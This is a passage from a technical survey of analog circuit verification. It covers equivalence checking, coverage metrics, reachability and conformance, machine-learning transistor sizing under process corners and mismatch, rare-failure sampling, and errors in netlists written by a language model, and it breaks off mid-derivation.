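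Vera checks a grid of points for the worst state. Coşkun, Hassan and colleagues (2024), a team from Bremen that included Hedrich, replaced the grid with a search in *Efficient Equivalence Checking of Nonlinear Analog Circuits using Gradient Ascent*. They calculate the direction in which ε grows fastest, step that way and repeat until they can go no further. They start from several inputs to avoid stopping at a local peak. Differences in states the circuit can't reach don't matter, so outside the set of starting states they keep each step within 30 degrees of the direction in which the circuit would move by itself.

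| Pair of circuits | Method | Largest relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter, one copy with an extra load | Vera, finest grid | 0.0002496 | 22.13 s |
| Band-pass filter, one copy with an extra load | Gradient ascent | 0.0002501 | 0.47 s |
| Transconductance amplifier | Vera | 0.3221 | 14.14 s |
| Transconductance amplifier | Gradient ascent | 0.2578 | 2.4 s |

The relative error is the largest ε divided by twice the highest rate in either circuit. It would be 0.024 for the resistor and capacitor. The amplifier's relative error of 0.2578 means the two versions differ at worst by about half of the highest rate, so it isn't safe to substitute one for the other without knowing where that happens.

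The search for the largest difference also found a smaller difference than the grid did. It may have missed the worst state, or the two tools may differ in which amplifier states they treat as reachable. Vera's result for the filter was 28 percent higher on its coarsest grid than on its finest, so the reported maximum depends on which points the tool checks.

Coşkun and colleagues write in their overview that grid methods check "a finite number of points". They list complete coverage only for linear circuits, and approximate coverage for nonlinear circuits without memory. The largest ε found at the sampled points can prove a bound only if there is a limit on how fast ε changes between them. If ε can change by at most 0.1 V/ns for each volt, and the points on a line are 0.2 V apart, ε between the points can exceed the sampled maximum by at most 0.01 V/ns. The margin that Fan and colleagues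 calculated around each simulation has a similar purpose.

### Simulations that visit every region

*Formal Verification Methodologies for Nonlinear Analog Circuits* (Steinhorst, 2011) begins with a manufactured oscillator that, like those at Rambus, sometimes failed to start. Its method divides a circuit's state space into small regions that follow the paths along which the voltages move. A program then looks for an input signal that drives the circuit through every reachable region and every transition between them. An ordinary simulator applies such signals to the two circuits being compared, and a program checks the results against each other. *Equivalence checking of nonlinear analog circuits for hierarchical AMS system verification* (Steinhorst and Hedrich, 2012) uses this approach to compare transistor netlists with behavioral models.

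A related paper, *Improving Verification Coverage of Analog Circuit Blocks by State Space-Guided Transient Simulation* (2010), claims that the results are sound for every possible state and input. That is true of the regions in the discrete model, but a simulation crosses each region only along particular paths. The claim therefore depends on the circuit behaving the same way in the rest of the region.

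The regions also provide a coverage measure, which Jones found missing in analog verification. *State-space coverage* is the share of the circuit's reachable regions that a simulation visits. Fürtig, Paschke and Hedrich compared this measure with the share of a model's code that a test executes in *Comparing Code Coverage Metrics for Analog Behavioral Models*. For a simple filter, one input signal executed 75 percent of the statements but visited only 9.6 percent of the states.

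A 730-line transistor model showed the opposite problem. One set of tests visited all of its states but executed only 67.2 percent of the branches in its code, because the test bench held one terminal at 0 V and the device parameters didn't change. Five other sets, with different terminal voltages and parameters, together executed every branch but visited only 40.7 percent of the states. Fürtig and colleagues recommend using both measures, and warn that full coverage doesn't guarantee a bug-free design.

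### How small differences add up

A simplified model deliberately leaves out some of the eigenvalues, so it can match its netlist only within a tolerance. The largest acceptable tolerance depends on where the block sits in the system.

Suppose three amplifiers are connected in series, each with a gain of 10, and each model's output is wrong by up to 1 mV. The second and third amplifiers together multiply the first error by 100, and the third multiplies the second error by 10. The total error at the end of the chain can reach 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 mV. A 1 mV tolerance that is acceptable for the last amplifier may therefore be far too loose for the first.

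Time has a similar effect. In the resistor and capacitor, a rate difference of at most 0.048 V/ns cannot push the two voltages more than 0.048 V apart, because the circuit keeps pulling both toward the input. An inverter pair near its balance point amplifies differences instead. If they grow by a factor of e every 20 ps, a constant rate difference of only 1 mV/ns separates the two voltages by about 0.44 V after 200 ps. A small ε therefore gives little assurance that the voltages stay close in a latch or comparator near a decision.

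Errors in different parts of a system can also depend on one another. In *Analog-/Mixed-Signal Verification Methods for AMS Coverage Analysis*, Barke, Fürtig and colleagues describe a circuit that controls the current through a light-emitting diode. They found that the effects of noise on its two reference voltages interact, so engineers can't set a noise limit for each voltage separately.

The same tutorial describes *affine arithmetic*, which tracks the source of each error. A program writes a quantity as x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + …, where each ε stands for one source of uncertainty and lies between −1 and 1. If two currents both equal (10 + ε₁) µA because they come from the same reference, their difference is exactly zero. This avoids the kind of overestimate that plain ranges gave for the resistor and capacitor.

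Barke and colleagues applied an extended form of this arithmetic to a behavioral model of a phase-locked loop, with a 10 percent tolerance on its currents and a range of starting voltages. The loop came within 0.1 percent of its 3.52 GHz target after 36,000 time steps and stayed there for the remaining 64,000. The analysis took 15 minutes, as long as 450 ordinary simulations of the same model. The analysis covered a wider range of currents than the proof by Althoff and colleagues, which allowed a 1 percent tolerance, but it didn't show that the loop stays locked forever.

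### Generating the model from the netlist

A program can also build the behavioral model from the transistors, so nobody has to write it by hand and then check it against them. In *Automatic Abstraction of Analog Circuits to Hybrid Automata*, Tarraf and Hedrich start from the points that Vera samples. Points with similar eigenvalues behave alike, so a clustering program groups them, then splits any group whose points lie in unconnected parts of the state space. Each resulting region becomes one mode of a hybrid automaton, with a single linear equation. The program encloses each region's points in a convex shape and places the switching conditions where neighboring regions meet.

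The main example is a low-pass filter whose amplifier can't drive the output beyond 1.5 V. Vera sampled 1,619 points, and the program found three regions in them: one where the filter works normally and one at each limit. The clustering fit well, with only 0.74 percent of the points not clearly belonging to their group, compared with 24 percent for a band-pass filter with eight transistors. Because each region has only one equation, some voltages jump when the automaton moves from one region to the next.

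Netlists extracted from a layout are harder, because parasitic resistances and capacitances add hundreds of eigenvalues. The original program kept only the dominant ones, and dropping the others can change even the circuit's gain for a constant input. In a model of a transmission line, that gain fell from 12.58 to 11.85. A 2024 refinement, Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich's *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Analog Circuits using State Space-Based Model Order Reduction*, instead fits the reduced equations to the circuit's response near zero frequency, which keeps the gain correct.

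| Circuit | Transistors | Order before and after | Largest error, old method | Largest error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | 2 | 38 → 2 | 0.132 | 0.010 |
| Low-pass filter | 11 | 24 → 2 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Voltage reference | 43 | 90 → 3 | 9.3 | 0.24 |
| Buffer, extracted from layout | 97 | 882 → 4 | 141 | 1.0 |

The order is roughly the number of equations, and the errors are relative to the circuit's response over a chosen range of frequencies. The buffer, with 97 transistors and 4,030 passive components, exceeds the 80-transistor limit that a 2020 paper gave for such methods. But the error of 1.0 outside the buffer's normal linear region is as large as the response itself, and the error inside that region is still 0.30.

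Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich demonstrated the reachability proof on the low-pass filter, where the errors are tiny. They proved that its output never falls to −2 V for a range of input steps, and that it responds within a set time. They also write that the reachability tool's sets can perfectly enclose the original circuit's behavior. Enclosing the buffer's behavior, at least, would require a much wider margin than rounding or small approximation errors do.

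Another of the group's methods adds such a margin directly. In *Automatic Modeling of Transistor Level Circuits by Hybrid Systems*, Tarraf and Hedrich give each region a range of equations instead of one, which introduces some over-approximation.

### Widening a model until it contains the measurements

Kochdumper, Tarraf and colleagues, in *Establishing Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Analog Circuits*, widen the model until it contains all the behavior they have recorded. Suppose a simplified model predicts an output of 1.00 V at some moment, while a detailed simulation gives 1.02 V. The program adds an uncertain input to the model so that its output can be anything from 1.00 to 1.02 V. If measurements of the real circuit then give 1.01, 1.03 and 1.05 V, the program adds an allowance of up to 0.03 V for measurement differences, which extends the range to 1.05 V. It does this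 for every recorded moment and every mode of the automaton, and tries to keep the added uncertainty small.

The team built a low-pass filter around a commercial amplifier and reduced its 19 equations to 2. They made two versions of the automaton, one with three modes and one with six. They recorded the response to six input signals, two constant voltages and four sine waves, and widened each model in about a minute and a half. The widened models also contained the measurements for two inputs that the program hadn't used. The team then used one of these models to prove that the output stays above −1.5 V for 0.2 seconds for any input between 0 and 3 V, and concluded that the real circuit meets this specification.

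That conclusion is too strong. Matthias Althoff, a member of the team, later explained in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) that, except for special kinds of system, no finite number of measurements determines a model uniquely, so engineers can check a real system's conformance but can't verify it. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) likewise limits the result to the samples taken. If a model's range exactly fits one voltage measured on 99 chips drawn at random, the next chip still has a 2 percent chance of falling outside it. Measurements of a single filter show even less about how other copies will vary.

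The 2024 paper also requires anyone using the model in a proof to compute its reachable sets with the same algorithm that established conformance, or with a less precise one. If the original algorithm over-approximated, some measurements may have fallen inside the reachable sets only because of the extra margin. A more precise algorithm would compute smaller sets from the same model, and these might exclude those measurements.

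Conformance also has to hold for the inputs a block receives in the finished system. According to *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), conformance covers all admissible initial states and input sequences. An amplifier model fitted to clean sine waves may not contain the amplifier's response to the distorted output of the block before it.

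### Analog neural networks with process variation

The most recent application, to analog neural networks, is much larger, with circuits of up to 100,000 transistors. These networks represent numbers as currents, so adding them takes only a wire. Small manufacturing differences change the results, and simulating their effect on circuits this large can take a day for a single input. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) replaced those simulations with a reachability analysis based on a model of one neuron.

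The neuron is a circuit in a 130-nanometer process. It adds its input currents, blocks negative sums and multiplies the result by one of 64 possible weights. More than 50 parameters of its transistor models can vary, but a sensitivity analysis showed that two of them, φ₁ and φ₂, cause most of the change in the output. For each of the 64 weights, the team fitted a cubic polynomial in these two parameters to Monte Carlo simulations and added one term, φ₃, for everything else:

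w = a₀₀ + a₁₀φ₁ + a₀₁φ₂ + … + a₀₃φ₂³ + φ₃.

Fitting all the polynomials took 12 minutes. The team then let φ₁ and φ₂ vary by up to three standard deviations and computed the set of possible outputs layer by layer. They represented the sets with *polynomial zonotopes*, which can have curved sides and preserve the dependence on φ₁ and φ₂ from one layer to the next. They failed to verify one example with ordinary zonotopes, which allow only linear terms, but could verify it with polynomial zonotopes.

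They tested networks that classify tumors, iris flowers and handwritten digits, and compared the computed sets with 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations. The last three columns show the share of test inputs classified correctly without variation, then the shares proved to be classified correctly for every φ₁ and φ₂ within two and within three standard deviations (σ).

| Network | Monte Carlo time per input | Time for the set | Samples inside the set | Accuracy, no variation | Verified, 2σ | Verified, 3σ |
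|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors | 1.5 hours | 9.5 s | 99.1% | 98% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 14 minutes | 1.2 s | 98.0% | 92% | 83% | 48% |
| Digits, fully connected | 8.2 hours | 1.8 s | 97.8% | 87% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional | 23.4 hours | 3.4 s | 99.5% | 93% | 64% | 28% |

The method saves a great deal of time, but the sets don't contain every simulation. For the fully connected digit network, about 22 of 1,000 samples fell outside them. This is partly intentional, because the team cut off the normal distributions at three standard deviations. The proof covers the polynomial model within chosen limits, and it doesn't hold for some of the simulated circuits.

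Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues infer from the 2σ column that about 95 percent of manufactured circuits would be usable. That figure is right for one normally distributed parameter, but if the two parameters vary independently, both stay within two standard deviations on only about 91 percent of chips. The convolutional network's verified accuracy at 2σ is 64 percent, compared with 93 percent without variation. Verified accuracy is a lower bound, so real chips may do better than the proof guarantees.

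The model also leaves out mismatch and noise, which the team plan to add. φ₁ and φ₂ now have the same values for every neuron on a chip, but modeling mismatch would require separate values for each transistor.

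## Amplifiers sized by machine learning: corners and random mismatch

The mismatch that the neural-network model left out is easy to simulate by drawing new values for each transistor before every run. Deciding how many runs are enough is harder, and it matters more now that machine-learning programs choose a circuit's component sizes, run the simulations and stop when the results pass.

Most of these programs only size a topology that a person has drawn. People also write the specification and the test bench. The main remaining risk is that a design passes every simulation used to check it but fails when it is fabricated.

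### Sizing for typical conditions

*AutoCkt* (Settaluri, Haj-Ali and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network to size amplifiers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a higher reward. Each attempt starts with every size in the middle of its range. The network receives the target specification, the current sizes and the simulated performance, then moves each size up or down one step or leaves it unchanged. The reward rises as the circuit gets closer to the target.

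The team trained the network on 50 random targets. For a two-stage amplifier with about 10^14 possible combinations of sizes, it then met 963 of 1,000 new targets within 30 simulations each. The successful attempts took 27 simulations on average, compared with 1,063 for a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines its best designs. The 37 missed targets all allowed very little current. Settaluri and colleagues suspect that no choice of sizes can meet them, but the failed searches don't prove this.

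Those simulations used typical device values. In *PPAAS*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) later trained AutoCkt at typical conditions and tested it at PVT corners. It met 3.2 percent of the targets for a two-stage amplifier, 5.2 percent for a comparator, and none for another amplifier or a voltage regulator. The comparison is slightly unfair to AutoCkt, because Settaluri and colleagues did use the worst result over several PVT conditions in one experiment. Still, it shows that passing at typical conditions is weak evidence that a design will pass at the corners.

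### The corner problem

Long and Zhu (2026), in *AnalogScout*, write the task as an optimization problem:

minimize P_typ(x)
subject to f_i(x, c) meeting s_i for every specification i and every corner c in C.

Here x lists the sizes, P_typ is the power at typical conditions, f_i is a measured quantity such as gain, s_i is its limit, and C is the chosen set of corners. Their amplifiers have 11 limits and nine corners, so a design must satisfy up to 99 conditions at once.

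Corners usually start from five process models: typical, both kinds of transistor fast, both slow, and two mixed cases. Engineers combine these with extreme and sometimes typical supply voltages and temperatures. Five processes, three voltages and three temperatures give 45 corners. To save simulations, Long and Zhu use the typical case and eight others. They simulate the slow and mixed models only at a low supply voltage, and the fast model only at a high one, each at −40 and 125 °C. This check would miss a fault that appears only with fast transistors and a low supply voltage.

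Even simulating all 45 corners can miss the worst case. The corners include it if the measured quantity is monotone in each condition, but many analog quantities aren't. Suppose a reference voltage follows the curve V = 1.205 − 0.000001·(T − 60)², where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The voltage is 1.1950 V at −40 °C, 1.2039 V at 27 °C and 1.2008 V at 125 °C. If the upper limit is 1.2045 V, the voltage passes at all three temperatures but fails at 60 °C, where it reaches 1.2050 V.

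In *Machine Learning based PVT Space Coverage and Worst Case Exploration*, Lin, Ye and Khan simulated a Texas Instruments design on a fine grid of voltages and temperatures. The supply current was worst at a corner, but an oscillator's frequency and a regulator's output voltage were both highest away from the corners.

To remedy this, they fit a curve to the 45 corner results, simulate the condition where the curve predicts the highest value, add the result and fit again. The search stops when 20 predictions in a row are lower than the highest value already found. The search took 76 rounds for the oscillator, and the conditions simulated in later rounds clustered where the frequency really was highest. Lin and colleagues also report a "PVT coverage", the share of all conditions at which the fitted curve predicts a pass. Because the curve could miss a narrow peak between simulated points,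 a circuit with 100 percent coverage could still fail.

Kim, Wang and colleagues tested their program, PPAAS, on three of their circuits at corners it had not trained on. PPAAS learned to size these circuits at 17 corners, the typical one and 16 extremes, and the team then tested its designs at all 45. To save time in training, it simulated the other corners only if a design had already met its target at the typical one. In testing, it met 92.6 percent of 500 new targets for the two-stage amplifier, 89.3 percent for the second amplifier and 69.6 percent for the comparator. PPAAS therefore met most targets at the 28 new corners too, but the published rates don't show how many failures came from those corners. For the regulator, which had the same nine corners in training and testing, it met 88.4 percent.

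### Mismatch and the area of a transistor

Corners move all transistors of one kind together. Mismatch makes each one slightly different, partly because its electrical behavior depends on a limited number of dopant atoms at random positions. A larger transistor averages over more atoms. Pelgrom's rule, named after the engineer Marcel Pelgrom, describes the effect:

σ = A / √(WL).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference in threshold voltage between two neighboring transistors drawn identically, W and L are their width and length, and A is a constant measured for the process. With A = 3 mV·µm, W = 1 µm and L = 0.1 µm, σ is 3/√0.1, or 9.5 mV.

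If these two transistors form the input pair of a comparator, this difference shifts its threshold. Suppose the specification allows a shift of up to 25 mV either way. That is 2.6 standard deviations, so about 0.8 percent of comparators fail. Making each transistor four times as large halves σ to 4.7 mV and cuts the failures to about one in 7 million. But larger transistors have more capacitance, so the circuit becomes slower or uses more power.

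This trade-off affects any program that minimizes power or area, because shrinking the transistors improves the typical result but increases the random spread, which a corner simulation doesn't include. An optimizer therefore has to recalculate the mismatch for each new set of sizes, as GLOVA and the yield optimizer described below do.

### How GLOVA searches

*GLOVA* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Korea University and the memory maker SK hynix, describes a program that sizes circuits for corners and mismatch together. The researchers tested it on three circuits in a 28-nanometer process. One is a latch that works as a comparator, with 14 sizes to choose and limits of 40 µW on power, 4 ns on each of its two delays, and 120 µV on noise. Another is a small amplifier with six sizes. The paper gives its noise limit as 130 millivolts, about a thousand times the latch's limit, which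 is probably a slip for microvolts. Running an optimizer would not reveal such a mistake, because it makes the target easier to meet.

The most demanding circuit is a memory chip's sense amplifier with its supporting circuitry, which has 12 sizes to set. It must produce a signal of at least 85 mV for both a stored 0 and a stored 1, using no more than 30 femtojoules per bit. Increasing the signal for one stored value tends to reduce it for the other.

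GLOVA begins with designs that meet the specification at typical conditions and simulates each at all 30 corners. A neural network called the actor then proposes a new design. GLOVA simulates it three times with random mismatch, at the corner that gave the worst recent result, and keeps only the lowest of the three rewards. The reward is 0.2 if the design meets every limit, and otherwise it is the sum of the relative shortfalls. For example, a delay of 5 ns against a limit of 4 ns contributes (4 − 5)/(4 + 5), or −0.11.

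Three runs give little information about the worst case. GLOVA therefore trains several other networks, together called the critic, on different selections of past results, and each predicts the worst reward of a proposed design. The critic's score is the average of these predictions minus three times their standard deviation. If the predictions average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the score is −0.11. The actor learns to propose designs with high scores, so it avoids designs for which the predictions differ widely.

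Before the full check, GLOVA estimates whether a design is likely to pass. It adds four standard deviations to the average of a few runs at each corner and compares the result with the limit. If three runs give delays of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 ns, the estimate is 3.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 4.0 ns, which only just passes. The full check starts with the conditions most likely to fail, and GLOVA returns to the search at the first failure.

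Kim, Park and colleagues used three versions of the full check. The first was one simulation at each of the 30 corners. The second was 100 simulations with local mismatch at each corner, 3,000 in total. The third was 1,000 simulations at each of six combinations of voltage and temperature, 6,000 in total, with both local mismatch and random process variation across the whole chip. They compared GLOVA with two earlier learning programs, PVTSizing and RobustAnalog. The table gives the number of simulations, including the final check. Where some searches failed, the percentage in brackets is the share that succeeded, and the count covers only the successful searches.

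| Circuit | Full check | GLOVA | PVTSizing | RobustAnalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latch | Corners | 83 | 186 | 442 |
| Latch | Local mismatch | 3,103 | 10,748 | 12,683 |
| Latch | Chip-wide and local variation | 8,809 | 31,221 | 75,920 |
| Amplifier | Corners | 248 | 322 | 2,151 |
| Amplifier | Local mismatch | 3,203 | 87,773 | 146,889 (95%) |
| Amplifier | Chip-wide and local variation | 6,461 | 293,076 | 361,066 (90%) |
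| Memory | Corners | 390 | 2,066 | 6,406 |
| Memory | Local mismatch | 6,916 | 300,332 | 557,050 (83%) |
| Memory | Chip-wide and local variation | 72,853 | 224,768 (87%) | 753,048 (53%) |

For the latch with local mismatch, 3,000 of GLOVA's 3,103 simulations were for the final check, so the search itself took only 103. Much of the reduction in simulations comes from abandoning bad designs early. Without the reordering of simulations, the memory circuit with local mismatch needed 253,738 simulations instead of 6,916. Replacing the ensemble of critic networks raised the count only to 18,232.

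GLOVA succeeded in every search, but a search ends only when a design passes GLOVA's own check. Its success rate therefore measures how reliably it finds such a design, not how many of its designs would pass someone else's check. Success rates also depend heavily on the circuits and targets. RobustAnalog always found a design that passed the corner check here, but in the PPAAS comparison it met no targets for two of the four circuits. On the comparator, it beat PPAAS with a success rate of 78.3 percent.

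The 6,000-run check may also cover less variation than its size suggests. Kim, Park and colleagues describe a sampling rule in which the program draws one chip-wide shift and then a set of mismatch values around it. If the software follows that rule literally, nearly all of the 1,000 runs at each voltage and temperature share the same chip-wide shift and differ only in mismatch. Drawing a new shift for every run would cover many more chips.

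### How much a clean set of runs supports

If a circuit fails with probability p, the chance that n independent random runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence when every run passes, which is about 3/n. So after 1,000 runs with no failures, we can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, at that confidence level.

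That may be good enough for a chip with one amplifier. But if a chip has 1,000 such blocks, each failing independently at a rate of 0.3 percent, only about 5 percent of chips (0.997^1000) will have every block working. Chip-wide variation tends to make blocks fail together, so more chips would work fully, but nobody could sell the design on that basis. Memory chips contain far more than 1,000 sense amplifiers, but manufacturers include spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones.

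In GLOVA's check with local mismatch, 100 runs without a failure at a corner support a failure rate below about 3 percent there. Pooling all 3,000 runs lowers that limit to 0.1 percent, but only as an average over the 30 corners. The average includes passes at −40 °C, which don't show that a chip will work reliably in a hot engine compartment.

Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million simulation runs without a failure. At 10 seconds each, those runs would take 347 days on one computer. A company could finish them in a little over eight hours on 1,000 computers, but an optimizer would have to repeat them for every candidate design to provide the same assurance for each. *HFMV* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) notes that makers of automotive electronics may require no more than one defective part per million. For rarer failures, about two in a billion, a commentator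 in *Reachability in Analog and AMS. Innovation in Verification* (Murphy, 2025) estimates that ordinary Monte Carlo would need 1.5 billion runs, which would take about 475 years at 10 seconds each.

### Looking for rare failures directly

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing device values from a distribution in which failures are common. It then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If ρ(ξ) is the real probability density of device values ξ and g(ξ) is the density used for sampling, the estimated failure rate is the average of

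ρ(ξ)/g(ξ) for runs that fail, and 0 for runs that pass.

Suppose a circuit fails when one normally distributed parameter is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in a million. If the program draws that parameter from a normal distribution centered at 4.75 instead of 0, about half of the runs fail. A failure exactly at the limit has a weight of about 0.0000126, and failures farther out have smaller weights. About 540 runs are enough to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10 percent, compared with 100 million for ordinary Monte Carlo simulation.

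The method depends on knowing where the failures are. If the circuit also fails at 4.75 standard deviations below the mean, the shifted samples would almost never include those failures, and the program would report half the true failure rate with the same small standard error. With dozens of random parameters, failures could occur in many more directions. The weights also depend on the process design kit correctly modeling devices nearly five standard deviations from typical, which are rare in any set of measurements.

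Scaled-sigma sampling instead widens all the random variation until failures are frequent, then extrapolates the failure rate back to the real variation. It doesn't require knowing the direction of a failure in advance, but it assumes that the extrapolation formula still holds where there are no failures to check it against.

Hu and colleagues combine a learned model with formal search. They train a statistical model on a limited number of simulations. For any set of parameters x, it predicts the circuit's performance ŷ(x) and gives a standard deviation σ̂(x) for its own uncertainty. If higher values are worse and T is the limit, a solver then looks through the whole permitted range of parameters for an x with

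ŷ(x) − Φ⁻¹(P)·σ̂(x) ≥ T,

where Φ⁻¹(P) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to probability P. With P near 1, the solver finds points that the model considers almost certain to fail. One ordinary simulation can confirm such a failure. If the solver finds no such point, the program lowers P to get less certain candidates, simulates them and trains the model again.

To pass a circuit, the program sets P near 0 and checks whether any point has even a small chance of failing. Suppose the limit is 4 ns, the predicted delay is 3.5 ns and its standard deviation is 0.1 ns. With P = 0.001, the left side is 3.5 + 3.09 × 0.1 = 3.81 ns, so the point passes. If the standard deviation were 0.2 ns, the left side would be 4.12 ns, and the program would need more simulations to pass the circuit.

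The solver can search exhaustively, but only over the learned model. If the model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence in an unsampled region, the solver's result will be wrong there too. The confidence level also applies to each point separately, so a 0.1 percent chance of failure at every point doesn't mean a 99.9 percent chance that the whole range is free of failures.

One exact search takes about nine minutes, so Hu and colleagues simplify the formula by replacing part of the model's variance with its lowest possible value. A solver can then do 1,000 searches in two minutes. The simplification is safe when looking for likely failures, because it can only add false candidates, which the exact formula then removes. But when P is near 0, a smaller variance makes the model look more certain than it is and can hide a point that should block a pass. A pass therefore needs the exact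 formula, or a simplification that uses the highest possible variance.

HFMV seems good at finding faults. Hu and colleagues tested it on an amplifier, a voltage regulator with 60 transistors and a power converter. One commentator in Murphy's article says it found failures in all three with fewer than 1,000 samples, while the other says the first failure took 600 to 1,500. Both report that scaled-sigma sampling found none, even with several times as many samples. But HFMV looks for any failure within a range and doesn't estimate how often it would occur, so it could reject a good circuit because of a combination of parameters that wouldn't occur in a billion manufactured chips.

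### Optimizing yield instead of passing a check

Yield is the share of manufactured circuits that meet every specification. In 2026, Tan, Zhao and colleagues made it the goal of the search in *Simulation-Efficient Analog Circuit Yield Optimization via Monte Carlo Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation*. Yield estimated from a fixed set of simulation runs gives an optimizer little guidance, because a small improvement in the component sizes usually leaves the estimate unchanged. If the gain must be at least 60 dB, for example, results of 59.9 and 40 dB both count as failures.

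Their program replaces each pass or failure with a smooth penalty,

(1/α)·ln(1 + e^(αδ)),

where δ is the amount by which the circuit misses a limit and α sets how sharply the penalty rises. It then moves all the sizes slightly in a random direction, and by the same amount in the opposite direction. It simulates both versions with the same random device values, so that any difference comes from the sizes. Four such pairs, or eight simulations, give the direction of the next step. Before using the penalty, the team checked on 81 trial designs per circuit that a lower average penalty generally went with a higher yield.

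On five circuits, the program reached an average estimated yield of 95 percent after 50 to 200 simulations, while the best competing method needed between one and eight times as many. These are few simulations, but the benchmarks are easier than a production circuit. They use a simple transistor model, and the team scaled the random variation separately for each circuit, by factors from 0.1 to 3, so the yields are a poor guide to those of an actual manufacturing process.

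### Why acceptance needs fresh conditions

Tan and colleagues scored every design on the same 80 sets of random device values, which the optimizers had not used. They then retested their program's designs on 1,000 new sets. A one-stage amplifier that had reached the 95 percent yield target in the first test had a yield of 93.4 percent in the second. The difference is well within the error of the smaller test, since a circuit with a yield of 93.4 percent has about a 39 percent chance of scoring 95 percent or more on 80 random samples.

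A group of designs with a high average yield can also include a bad one. For a two-stage amplifier, the designs from five searches had an average yield of 97.6 percent in the larger test, but one of them had a yield of only 87.8 percent. A company therefore has to test the particular design it will manufacture.

The problem is worse if the optimizer reuses the same random values throughout its search to make designs easier to compare, because it can then fit the design to those values. Suppose it shrinks the comparator's input pair until the worst of 1,000 fixed mismatch draws only just meets the limit. The optimizer reports no failures, but another 1,000 draws would have a 50 percent chance of including a worse one. A chip with 1,000 of these comparators therefore has a 50 percent chance of containing one that fails.

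Using new random draws for every design helps, but a flawed design can still pass by chance if the program keeps trying. A circuit that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 new ones. If a search submits ten such circuits, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one passes. The usual 95 percent confidence applies to one test of a design chosen beforehand, not to the first success in a series. An output gate should therefore run only after the search has finished, and test the chosen design once with random draws that the search hasn't used. If the design fails and goes back to the optimizer, the next test needs new draws.

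Programs that minimize power also tend to produce designs with very little margin at the corners included in the search, because they keep reducing power until they reach a limit. AnalogScout uses a language model to edit a netlist and other programs to calculate and refine the sizes. It reduced the typical power of one amplifier from 451 to about 61 µW. Across three amplifiers, its designs used 43.3 percent less power than a standard optimizer's designs, with the same 16,000 simulations. Every reported design met its specification at all nine corners in AnalogScout's own evaluator.

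Long and Zhu then remeasured 156 designs from all the methods with independent scripts, and 46 failed. Six exceeded a limit by up to 0.5 percent. The other 40 failed only a requirement that the transistors stay at least 50 mV inside their intended operating region at every corner. The search had checked that requirement only at the typical corner. The standard optimizer's designs failed about as often as AnalogScout's.

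The best design for each amplifier also had to reach a 95 percent yield in 500 Monte Carlo runs with mismatch. One of the three designs passed everything. Another missed its limit on settling time by 0.15 percent at one corner. The third failed the new measurements and had a yield of 91.4 percent. The search had not included mismatch, so meeting every limit at nine corners did not show that a design could tolerate it.

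An independent acceptance check should add temperatures and voltages between the corners, as well as combinations that the search left out. It should measure everything in the specification at every condition, using scripts that the optimizer can't change.

### After layout

Layout parasitics change the circuit that the optimizer sized. Settaluri and colleagues tested this effect on an amplifier in a 16-nanometer process. They trained the network on simulations without a layout and did not train it further. Then, for each new set of sizes, another program drew a layout following rules written by an expert, extracted the parasitics and simulated the result.

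It met all 40 new targets, but took 23 steps on average instead of 10, and each simulation took 91 seconds on average instead of 2.4. It had learned which sizes to change to raise the gain or the bandwidth, and these relationships still held after layout even though the measured values had shifted. The layouts also passed a check that they contained the same components and connections as the netlist. Like a digital equivalence proof, this check gives a definite yes or no, but it does not test gain, bandwidth or mismatch.

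GLOVA and AnalogScout have no layout step, so their results apply to circuits without these parasitics. Layout can also affect mismatch, because Pelgrom's rule in the form above applies to neighboring transistors with the same surroundings, and a pair placed far apart or next to different structures can differ more. Acceptance runs therefore have to use the netlist extracted from the finished layout. For the 16-nanometer amplifier, 6,000 sequential runs would take four hours with the pre-layout netlist and more than six days with the extracted one.

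## Language-model netlists and test benches that run but are wrong

The sizing programs in the previous section adjusted topologies that people had drawn, but a language model can write a whole netlist, including connections that no engineer would make. The easiest check is whether a simulator runs the netlist. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, measured the errors that this check misses.

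Hedayati Pirouzan gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 150 circuit descriptions in Persian, English or Spanish. The model listed each component's type, value and nodes in a fixed format, and ordinary code turned the list into a netlist. Each circuit then went through four checks.

| Check | Circuits that passed, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Format: the list follows the fixed format | 147 |
| Structure: the circuit has a ground, every pin connects to another pin, and no source has its terminals shorted together | 124 |
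| Simulation: the free simulator ngspice runs the netlist | 133 |
| Components: the circuit contains the requested parts | 111 |

The structural check and the simulator, ngspice, both accepted 117 circuits and both rejected 10. Their results differed on the other 23. The structural check rejected 16 circuits that ngspice ran without an error or warning, and ngspice rejected 7 that passed the structural check. In 12 of the 16, the model included exactly the requested components but left one terminal unconnected.

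### A voltage divider with a loose end

Hedayati Pirouzan wrote two netlists for a voltage divider, without a language model, to see what a loose terminal can cause. Each line gives a component's name, its two nodes and its value, and node 0 is ground.

```
Correct          Loose end
V1 in 0 5        V1 in 0 5
R1 in a 1k       R1 in a 1k
R2 a 0 1k        R2 a b 1k
```

Two equal resistors should halve the 5 V supply, and ngspice gives 2.50 V at node a for the correct netlist. In the incorrect netlist, R2 ends at node b, which connects to nothing else. ngspice then gives 5.00 V at node a, with no error message.

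The simulator's arithmetic is right. The currents leaving each node must sum to zero, so

(a − 5)/1000 + (a − b)/1000 = 0 at node a, and
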